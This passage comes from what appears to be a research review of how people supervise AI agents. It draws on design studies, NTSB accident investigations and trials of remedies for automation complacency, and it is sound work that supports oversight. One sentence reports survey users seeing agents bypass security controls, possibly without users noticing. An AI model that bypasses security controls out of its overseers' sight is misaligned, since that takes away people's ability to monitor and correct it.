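Independent studies of creative professionals are much smaller, and most asked people to describe their work or react to a tool. In *Imagining Design Workflows in Agentic AI Futures*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and colleagues (2025) gave ten people in Britain a story about a team working with an imaginary agent to design a hiking app. The paper describes them as professional designers, though most had research titles. The participants were happy for an agent to do routine work such as resizing, colour adjustments and batch processing, but wanted people to keep making the creative decisions.

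Participants would allow the agent more or less freedom depending on the stage of the work. One, called Julia in the study, would welcome its suggestions while she was exploring ideas, but not when she was under pressure and had a plan to carry out. Another, Dylan, objected to a scene in which Idy listened to a designer's spoken idea and executed it before the designer could look.

*CraftTrace* (2026) interviewed film and video professionals with an average of 17 years' experience for forty minutes, after a fifteen-minute introduction to a new editing agent. They could also see giving the agent more freedom during exploration and keeping tighter control in production. One theme of the interviews was that editing a whole video depends on knowing what not to change. These were opinions about the researchers' own tool after a short introduction, so they are weak evidence of what the professionals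 would do with a deadline.

*Harnessing LLMs Without Surrendering Control* (2026) describes how people who write visual data stories, which combine charts and text, have used AI. They handed over coding, debugging and data processing but kept control of the narrative. They spent some of the effort they saved on checking the facts, the tone and whether the story matched the data. One participant said, "Now I become someone who reviews its content output".

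All three groups would leave execution to the agent and keep direction for themselves. On the poster job, this could let errors in execution go unnoticed. Resizing can lower the resolution, a colour adjustment can leave a file in RGB, and a batch operation can put another shop's price on twenty posters. A designer who regards these tasks as chores and attends only to the loaf and the headline could make every creative decision and still send the printer files with errors.

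People may also keep a task for reasons unrelated to catching errors. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of people's views on agents in everyday life and work, found that their preferences depended partly on how much they valued doing the activity themselves. An illustrator may keep the drawing because she enjoys it and hand over the export settings, which she doesn't enjoy, even if that is where the agent makes mistakes.

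Preferences also change with use. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Human End?*, interviewed 17 Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. At first, the painters wanted to keep AI away from observation, originality and their signature. Later they used it for references, backgrounds, rough sketches and drafts to show clients, though copyright, authorship and creative labour still limited what they would hand over. Their 2021 answers would have been a poor guide to their later habits, and surveys about agents may become outdated just as quickly.

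### Answers that depend on the question

In a broader survey, *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers*, Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami (2026) asked 337 designers from 40 countries and regions about their most recent project. In the first phase, when designers explore the problem, 74% had used AI, compared with 43% in the last phase, delivery, when files leave the studio. The survey covered AI tools in general, most commonly ChatGPT, and didn't ask about supervising agents. It also used a convenience sample, with 43% of respondents in Iran. Still, if designers use AI least in delivery, many of their views on how to supervise an agent at that stage probably rest on little practice.

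The same survey shows how much question format can affect answers. Designers reported using AI more often when asked about each phase separately than when they ticked steps on a general list. ChatGPT was a tick-box option for three of the four phases but not for the third, development, where only 22 people typed it in. Some of the difference between phases may therefore come from the questionnaire.

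### Failures that nobody reports

Surveys, interviews and forums can include only failures that someone noticed, and people tend to post about the ones that annoyed or alarmed them. Suppose agents make 100 posters with a hidden town name and 100 with a wrong price. Designers notice 90 of the hidden names but post about only three, because they are easy to fix. They notice 20 of the wrong prices and post about ten, because those posters have already gone to print. A forum reader would conclude that wrong prices were about three times as common, although the two faults were equally common. Nobody can correct for this from the posts alone, because they don't show how many faults people missed or didn't report.

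Mittal and colleagues recognised this and used Reddit only to find out what kinds of failure exist. Their survey better indicates how many people have met each kind, but it counts only the failures they noticed. Five of 17 people reported an agent bypassing a security control, but the true number could be much higher because agents may do this where users can't see it. Asking people how sure they are doesn't help much, since most of those who missed a defect in the coding experiment were confident in the result.

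Wanting control does not show that people use it. Many of the experienced users who let Anthropic's programming agent run without approving each step might also agree that a person should have the final say, which would be consistent if they reviewed the finished work. To find out whether people use their control, a survey would have to ask what they did on a particular job, as Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami did with the most recent project. It could ask a designer, for example, how many files from the agent's last batch she had opened.

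## What accident investigations show

Unlike surveys and forums, accident investigations start from an obvious failure. Investigators then use logs, recordings and interviews to work out when the operator could first have seen it coming. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, did this after accidents involving a cruise ship in 1995 and a self-driving test car in 2018. In both cases, people were supervising an automatic system that usually worked. Neither system used a language model, and watching the sea is different from checking a folder of PDFs, but an operator could easily make some of the same mistakes on the bakery posters.

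### A cruise ship seventeen miles off course

On 10 June 1995, about 34 hours after leaving Bermuda for Boston, the Royal Majesty ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard. It was 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, but the grounding cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a cable that had come apart at the ship's GPS antenna.

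The autopilot took its position from the GPS receiver. When the receiver lost the satellite signal, 52 minutes after departure, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, the compass heading and the speed. This estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship sideways. Apart from a brief recovery in the first hour, the receiver stayed in this mode for the rest of the voyage. The ship drifted west while the map on the officers' console showed it on course.

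The receiver gave a warning by chirping for one second, then displaying "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite position) in small letters. But the receiver stood in the chart room behind the console, and the installer hadn't connected its switch for a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid when it sent them to the autopilot. Raytheon, the receiver's maker, assumed that the autopilot would check this mark. STN Atlas, the autopilot's maker, hadn't programmed it to do so, because its designers expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank data or a position that stopped changing.

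The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the position the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed until the ship reached the shoal.

The officers' manual checks had the same weakness. Every hour, as the captain required, the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart using coordinates from the GPS receiver. The captain then compared the chart with the electronic map, and they matched because both relied on that receiver. Similarly, a designer who checks fifty posters against the faulty spreadsheet they came from will miss the spreadsheet's errors.

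The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which calculated positions from land-based radio signals and showed the right location after the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found that their positions differed by about a mile. By then the ship was probably more than ten miles off course, so his account is hard to accept. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

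| 10 June | What the officers could have noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| All day | "DR" and "SOL" on the GPS display | They copied the coordinates and missed the letters, although they knew what the letters meant |
| 18:45 to 19:20 | A radar target where they expected the first buoy of the shipping lane, but no sight of the buoy itself in the sun's glare | The chief officer told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy; it was probably a different one, 15 miles away |
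| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then several high red lights on the port side, which the lookouts reported | The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing; the red lights were on Nantucket |
| 21:45 and about 22:00 | No sign of the second buoy | The second officer told the captain both times that he had seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | Blue and white water straight ahead, which a lookout reported | The second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing |
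| 22:25 | | The ship ran aground |

The second officer later testified that he hadn't seen the buoy but had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had missed it. He used the faulty GPS to dismiss evidence that it was wrong. A designer could make the same mistake. Suppose the manager of the Leeds shop writes that the price on her poster looks high, and the designer looks it up in the spreadsheet, finds the same figure and replies that it's correct.

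Two other devices could have exposed the error. The depth alarm was normally set to sound when there was less than three metres of water under the ship, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. At three metres, it would have sounded several times before the grounding, perhaps as early as 40 minutes before. The bell log, an automatic recorder at the back of the bridge, had been recording courses of 197° and 0° since the first afternoon, while the ship was steering about 336°. Similarly, an agent's trace can't help an operator catch a mistake in a poster if nobody reads it before the poster is printed.

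### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The operator was alone in the car, and her job was to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the steering wheel, and take over in an emergency. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

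| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the place where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down, though the car was on a curve and even an attentive driver might not have seen the pedestrian yet |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and discards the record of her movement each time | Still looking down; from 3.9 seconds an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view |
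| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, then holds back emergency braking for one second without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer left |

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The design relied on the operator to handle a real emergency but didn't alert her when one began. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

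The operator told investigators that she had been using a tablet on the console, which displayed the route and let her record unusual events. The tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it, and records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down.

The NTSB calls this prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Her behaviour meets Moray and Inagaki's test, because a driver can't sensibly look away from a city street for five seconds at 44 miles an hour. It is less certain that the system's good record caused the distraction. Investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed video of her earlier trips, so nobody can say whether she watched the road closely at first and relaxed later, or looked at her phone from the beginning.

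Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then made recording simpler by giving the driver a tablet, and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. The NTSB argues that a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties. In Skitka's experiment, pairs missed as many events as people flying alone, which gives reason to doubt that a second person would have spotted much more. But someone in the next seat might well have kept the driver from watching television.

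Uber's cameras had already recorded other operators breaking the rule against using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 such operators, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. This operator had no disciplinary record and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

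Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, and its standard equipment avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain, though, a standard car either missed a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. Similarly, a studio might turn off InDesign's preflight check because its warnings kept interrupting the agent, and the designer would then be the only one checking for missing fonts.

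### How the investigators divided responsibility

In each report, the NTSB names a probable cause and then lists contributing factors.

| | Royal Majesty | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The officers' overreliance on automation; the company's failure to train them properly; faults in the bridge system's design and operating procedures; the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course | The operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her |
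| Contributing factors | Inadequate international standards for training officers and for designing, installing and testing bridge systems | Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all resulting from its inadequate safety culture; the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk; Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing |

The probable cause of the ship accident includes the company and the equipment as well as the officers, while in Tempe it includes only the operator's inattention. The Tempe recommendations don't support reading this ranking as a way of excusing Uber. All six went to organisations: the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators, and Uber. None calls for operators to pay more attention, although two call for Arizona and other states to require developers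 to plan for inattention.

The ship's officers had little preparation for a silent failure. The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May and was standing watches alone three weeks later, after on-the-job training with no classes or exam. STN Atlas sold courses on its autopilot, but the cruise company hadn't bought any, and no rule required it to. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly. The NTSB wanted better training, but also alarms that keep sounding until someone turns them off and bridge systems that compare independent position receivers.

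These findings don't determine who should pay. The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars its reports from use as evidence in civil lawsuits over the accidents they cover. If twenty bakery posters were printed with the wrong prices, the client could still hold the designer to her contract, whatever caused the mistake.

An NTSB-style investigation would also look for other causes. Perhaps the client sorted one column of the spreadsheet separately, the agent's trace recorded "exported" but not which rows it had used, and the studio had dropped its proofreader the month before. A designer who works alone may be responsible for several of these causes, since she chooses the agent, its settings and how long to spend checking.

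### What a case can and cannot show

A well-investigated accident can show that a sequence of events is possible. The Royal Majesty's officers plotted the ship's position every hour for more than a day without learning that it was off course. That gives a designer enough reason to ask where the figures in her own check come from, even if she can't say how often such a check fails.

The quality of a case depends on its records. Both investigations had automatic logs that could contradict what people remembered or claimed. For an accident with an agent, such as one that deletes a client's files, investigators would need to know what the operator asked for, which steps she approved, and what she saw while she could still have stopped it. The trace may show which steps she approved and part of what she asked for. It won't normally show whether she read a prompt before approving it, and a user's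 account on a forum may be incomplete for the same reasons that the Uber operator's was wrong.

Some conclusions about what would have prevented an accident are also stronger than others. A depth alarm set to three metres would have sounded, because the water was shallow enough. It is less certain that the second officer would have acted on it, since he had already ignored several reports from the lookouts. Investigators also know the outcome, so the red lights stand out to them but may not have to him. The NTSB allows for this in one instance, when fishermen radioed a cruise ship near the Royal Majesty's true position almost two hours before the grounding. It considers it reasonable that the second officer didn't respond, because the call conveyed no urgency and gave a position 17 miles from where he thought he was.

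No single case shows how often such accidents happen. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode across all its sites between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. None of these figures measures how often operators looked away from the road.

Studying only failures can also make an ordinary habit look dangerous. Suppose a studio runs 1,000 batch jobs, and its designers open a few files in 800 of them and every file in the other 200. Eight jobs in the first group and two in the second end in a reprint. Someone who investigates only the ten reprints will find that designers spot-checked eight of them, and may blame the spot checks. But 1% of the jobs in each group ended in a reprint. To see that, the investigator would also have to count the jobs that went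 well, and people seldom write reports about those.

The Tempe recordings show that the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road. That was more than five times as long as the glance that preceded the collision. The car drove on without incident, and her supervisors would probably never have watched the video if the crash hadn't happened.

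## Trials of ways to keep operators attentive and skilled

Uber had recordings of its operators using their phones but rarely watched them. More of the operators might have kept their eyes on the road if they had expected someone to look. Researchers have tested this idea and several others for keeping people attentive to automated work. They have also begun to measure whether working with AI weakens the knowledge people need to check its work. Few of them recorded how much time a remedy takes, although a freelance designer has to give up her own time for it.

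### Answering for the check

Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, ran six experiments with 1,370 people, who imagined themselves in office jobs and decided whether to use text that an AI system had written. In one, participants imagined working for a marketing agency whose client, a clothing shop, wanted four social media posts. Two of the AI-written posts contradicted the client's information. One said the shop never closed, and the other promised free shipping on every order, although the client offered it only on orders above $50.

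Half of the participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. The others read that a basic check was enough and that the posts could go straight to the client. Participants who rated themselves less accountable also rated themselves more complacent, and the more complacent ones were more likely to accept the wrong posts.

But the effect on what people accepted was small. The table shows how the odds of accepting a mistake changed when someone felt one point less accountable. For someone who would otherwise accept the mistake half the time, 17% higher odds mean accepting it 54% of the time.

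| Mistake in the AI's text | Change in odds through complacency | Remaining change in odds (never statistically significant) |
|---|---|---|
| The shop is always open | +17% | +1% |
| Every order ships free | +15% | −24% |
| Customers praised the choice of colours | +12% | −8% |
| A car offer also applies in the showroom | +11% | +8% |

For the free shipping post, the second change outweighs the first, so someone who feels less accountable is slightly less likely to accept the mistake, although the second change could be due to chance. The analysis also relies on self-ratings, and part of the link may come from conscientious people who feel responsible and check carefully whatever their instructions. The experiments support accountability as a way to make people feel less complacent, but they are weak evidence that it makes people catch more mistakes.

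Two further experiments bear on how to assign responsibility. In one, about a customer's refund, feeling less accountable was clearly linked to complacency only when the task was complicated and the participant had several other urgent jobs. In the other, about a warranty claim, some participants expected the company to judge them on following its procedure, and others on the result. Complacent participants leaned towards accepting a wrong letter only if they expected to be judged on procedure. The Royal Majesty's officers, who plotted a useless position every hour because the captain required it, are an extreme example of following a procedure. A studio might do better to tell the bakery designer that she will be held responsible for wrong prices than to have her sign a checklist.

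Le and Kunz do not report checking times. Five of the six experiments used general online participants, the sixth used 160 people who worked in retail, and no participant risked a real client or job.

### Editing the agent's plan

Adobe's Plan Mode asks the user to approve the agent's steps before work begins. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a similar arrangement with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The agent carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Some participants could edit its plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result.

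| Task | Agent's plan | Correct with neither | Correct when people edited the plan | Correct when people checked each action | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars | Faulty | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Faulty | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change an alarm | Good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
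| Book return flights | Good | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Neither kind of involvement reliably improved average results. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent would carry out only one of them. Editing the plan could fix this, but about nine in ten people who had the option to edit it still ended with a wrong result. In the alarm task, where the plan was already right, people who edited it made the outcome worse. In the trip task, the agent tended to pick an itinerary that broke the user's instructions, and only people who checked its actions had a chance to stop it.

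Whether plan editing raises the overall success rate depends on how often plans are bad. Editing raised the rate by about 11.5 points in the currency task, where the plan was faulty, and lowered it by about 13.5 points in the alarm task, where the plan was good. If all plans resembled these two, editing would help overall only when more than 54% of them were faulty. If good plans were more like the one in the flight task, where editing lowered the rate by about 3.5 points, the threshold would fall to 23%. Two tasks are too few to establish the threshold, but they show that a person who improves bad plans can still do net harm if most plans are good.

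The faulty plans looked convincing. On each of those three tasks, at least 73% of every group misjudged whether the plan would lead to a correct result. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Experienced programmers also treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) that Mitchell and colleagues cite. But in *Plan-Then-Execute*, the result was wrong in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was good. After approving a sensible plan for the fifty posters, the designer would still need to open and check some of them.

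People who edited plans also reported more mental demand and frustration, and were less confident in the plan. He and colleagues expected a session to take half an hour and paid participants who did both kinds of checking for an extra ten minutes. This suggests that doing both took a third more time, for a gain of two points that could easily be due to chance.

Current products should do better than this. GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than the models in today's agents. The participants also had to follow a strict format in which each numbered step became exactly one action, and some of the damage may have come from people breaking it. A designer can write "crop instead" beside a step and let the agent rewrite the plan. She also knows her subject, whereas the participants had no special knowledge of currency trading.

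A sensible plan can still hide a mistake. To address this, a participant in the study suggested planning, testing, observing the result and then returning to the plan. Approving one sample poster works this way, since the designer judges the plan by what it produces.

### Questions that make people think first

A designer who sees the agent's poster before she has thought about the design herself may just agree with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think at the moment of decision. For example, a program can ask for the user's own answer before showing its recommendation, or let the user choose whether and when to see it.

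In their experiment, these devices reduced people's reliance on wrong recommendations more than explaining the recommendations did. But people's trust in a design and liking for it did not match their performance with it, so a company that relied on customer surveys might remove the version that helped most. The devices worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so those most inclined to skip a check may benefit least.

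On the poster job, a program could ask the designer for the price of the Leeds loaf before it shows her the Leeds poster. If she looks it up in the client's own list, she has independent evidence and will probably notice a difference. If she looks it up in the faulty spreadsheet, she learns nothing from the extra work. A crop is harder to check this way because she can't write down the right answer in advance, but she could note what the landscape version must include, such as the whole loaf and some space for the headline, and then compare the poster with her note.

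Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) have since brought the technique closer to agents in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, which applied it to plans that an AI system proposes for writing tasks. Their outcomes included reliance on the plans and how critically people believed they had thought. Reliance is the more useful outcome for a designer deciding whether to use such prompts, because most people in the coding experiment who missed a defect had felt confident about their checking.

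### Practice with failures and planted mistakes

Telling people that a machine can fail does little, as Skitka's experiment with students showed, but letting them see it fail may do more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured how many readings people opened to verify an automatic diagnosis. Participants who had seen the aid make mistakes in a training session later verified its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could be wrong.

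Their study used a simulated process plant. The closest result with an AI agent comes from the coding experiment, where participants improved between rounds. They all got feedback on their mistakes, though, so practice alone may explain some of the improvement.

A studio could train a designer this way with last month's posters. A colleague would put five faults into the fifty files, such as a wrong price, a missing bleed and a replaced logo, then show her which ones she had missed. At two minutes a file, the exercise would take an hour and forty minutes. She might improve only at finding the kinds of fault she had practised on, so the colleague should choose faults that agents have made.

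Planted errors can be used during normal work as well as in training. In airport security, software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags without telling screeners which ones. Mitchell and colleagues propose doing the same with agents' work and call the planted errors "canaries". If an overseer misses one, her employer could give her a break, different work or more training. They cite research on baggage screening as the precedent, including work by Buser and colleagues (2025) on whether planted images reliably and validly measure a screener's performance, which is a different question from whether they make screeners better at finding real weapons. Mitchell and colleagues did not test canaries on people who supervise agents.

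There are three practical difficulties with this on the poster job:

- **Too few to measure.** With one planted price a month, a designer who caught six in a year would have a detection rate of 50%, but her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 21% and 79%.
- **Leftover faults.** If she misses a planted price, someone has to remove it before the file reaches the printer. A script that keeps a list of the planted faults could do this, but a fault in the script would create real errors.
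- **Working alone.** A freelancer can't hide a mistake from herself, though she could let a program change one price at random and tell her which after she has approved the batch.

Besides allowing measurement, planted errors make faults more common, so people expect to find them and have a reason to look. The extra checking time is hard to estimate, because the designer should have been opening the files anyway. But an employer could also use the resulting records to rank staff, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

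### Learning less while the AI works

All these remedies assume that the operator can recognise a fault when she sees it. Someone who learns a program by directing an agent may never acquire that ability, and someone who already has it may lose it. Researchers have studied these two risks in different ways.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised trial on learning. Both are researchers at Anthropic, which sells programming agents and so had little to gain from an unfavourable result. Fifty-two software developers, mostly junior, completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI chat assistant, and the others had only web search and documentation. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio.

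Developers who used AI scored 50% on average and those who worked without it scored 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill most like diagnosing an agent's mistake. Engineer's Codex reports that the AI group finished in a median of about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, but with so few people the difference could be chance. The developers who used AI therefore understood less and saved perhaps three or four minutes.

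Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The researchers assigned people to AI or no AI, but the participants chose how to use it, so more curious or more capable developers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. Still, a junior designer could sensibly try asking the agent why the poster needs bleed and then setting the bleed herself.

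The trial doesn't show that AI reduces a skill people already have. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have grown or closed after a month of using Trio. The participants used a chat assistant, and a full agent, which does the whole job while the person waits, could leave them with even less practice.

Other work suggests that the design of an AI system affects how much people learn. In a trial reported in *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who used a tutoring system gained 0.56 standard deviations more than people who used a plain assistant (95% interval 0.10 to 1.05). The advantage over a version in which a language model acted as a teacher was smaller and could have been zero. The trial compared only AI systems, so it doesn't show whether people would have learned more without AI, but it does make it less likely that every kind of AI help harms learning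 equally. Tutoring systems are built to teach, though, while designers use agents to produce work such as posters, and few clients will accept delays for explanations of topics like colour profiles.

### Losing a skill that one had

The best-known evidence on people who are already skilled comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Mitchell and colleagues, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found growths in a smaller share of the later examinations.

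This resembles Bainbridge's prediction about plant operators, and it concerns experienced doctors doing their own job with real patients. But the study was observational, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or something else in the clinics may have changed. Doctors may also have chosen which patients to examine without AI. A randomised trial would have to withhold the system from some doctors for months, which clinics may be unwilling to do if it helps find cancers.

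The parallel with design is partial. Spotting a growth and noticing that the loaf looks like plastic both take fast visual recognition. Remembering to check a font licence is a different kind of knowledge, and a written list can replace some of it. A designer could also look up the bleed whenever she needs it, though she might lose her eye for colour without noticing.

Supervising an agent can also build skill. An operator who opens an agent's file, finds a broken link and traces it to a moved folder has practised troubleshooting. In the trials described so far, people lost the most skill when they let the AI do the work and accepted the result. That finding may not apply to an operator who checks every file closely, but if checking takes up most of the time the agent saved, she has less reason to use one.

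### More friction or fewer interruptions

Mitchell and colleagues argue that products should deliberately make some moments of supervision harder. People usually judge routine decisions quickly by rule of thumb, and find it hard to switch to careful reasoning mid-task. An approval button encourages quick judgement. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want agents to ask questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?", and employers to set time aside for work without AI.

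The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approvals to judge and train AI systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that reveal problems, making it even easier to approve work without thinking. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it in any product.

The bakery designer could practice without AI by laying out five of the fifty posters by hand each month. At fifteen minutes each, this would take her 75 minutes. Whether five posters would be enough to keep her skills intact is unknown.

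Involving operators more also has drawbacks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that supervision can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for having an agent, which is that it works by itself. The plan-editing trial by He and colleagues adds evidence that involvement can damage good work as well as slow it down. They recommend fitting the amount of involvement to the task and the user instead of fixing it in advance. Anthropic went further and had a second model review most of its programming agent's actions, so users rarely see a prompt.

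The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Mitchell and colleagues also treat expert attention as scarce. They want software to check whatever needs no judgement, and agents to present related changes together instead of asking about each one. On the poster job, answering a twenty-second question before each of three hundred changes would take the designer 100 minutes, and by the end they would be approving changes without reading them. It would take one minute to answer three such questions, one before the first export, one before the full batch and one before the files go to the printer.

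If the problem is badly placed interruptions, the designer can spend the time that fewer prompts would save on other clients. Mitchell and colleagues would instead have her spend part of it on work that the agent could do faster, because they expect her judgement to decline otherwise. They reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts on the user's behalf. That is a reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

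Compulsory practice wastes time if skills decline slowly or are easy to recover. But if they decline quickly and people don't notice, leaving practice up to them won't work, because they will feel competent until a serious mistake gets through. The colonoscopy study gives reason to worry about this quick, unnoticed decline, and the quiz results suggest that beginners face a separate problem. To settle the question for design, researchers could follow production artists for a year, have some of them make a tenth of their files by hand, and test all of them on planted faults every month.

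### Tested on agents or borrowed

| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Did participants supervise an agent? | Known cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability for checking | Imagined office jobs | No, they judged finished text | Not reported |
| Editing plans and approving actions | Everyday tasks in a simulation | Yes | About 10 minutes on top of 30 for both together |
| Prompts to think first | Decisions with AI recommendations; AI plans for writing | Partly, in the writing study | Not established |
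| Practice with failures | Simulated process plant | No | The length of the training |
| Planted errors | Baggage screening | No | Little, apart from removing missed errors |
| Regular work without AI | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, not tested | No | Depends on the amount of practice |

Plan editing is the only remedy in the table with a full trial on people directing an agent, and its average benefit was close to zero. When Microsoft researchers tested shorter displays on a browsing agent, people rejected wrong answers faster but were no better at finding them.

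Remedies borrowed from other fields may still work, since checking an agent's posters and checking a diagnosis pose several of the same problems. But the people in those studies usually had one recommendation to judge and a known right answer. An operator with fifty files has to decide which ones to open, and which of several hundred details to compare with what. A prompt or a deliberately planted wrong price can make her look harder at a poster she has opened, but it helps with the forty she left closed only if it also leads her to open more files. Trials with agents would need to measure how many files operators open as well as how many faults they find, and last longer than the single session used in the agent experiments.
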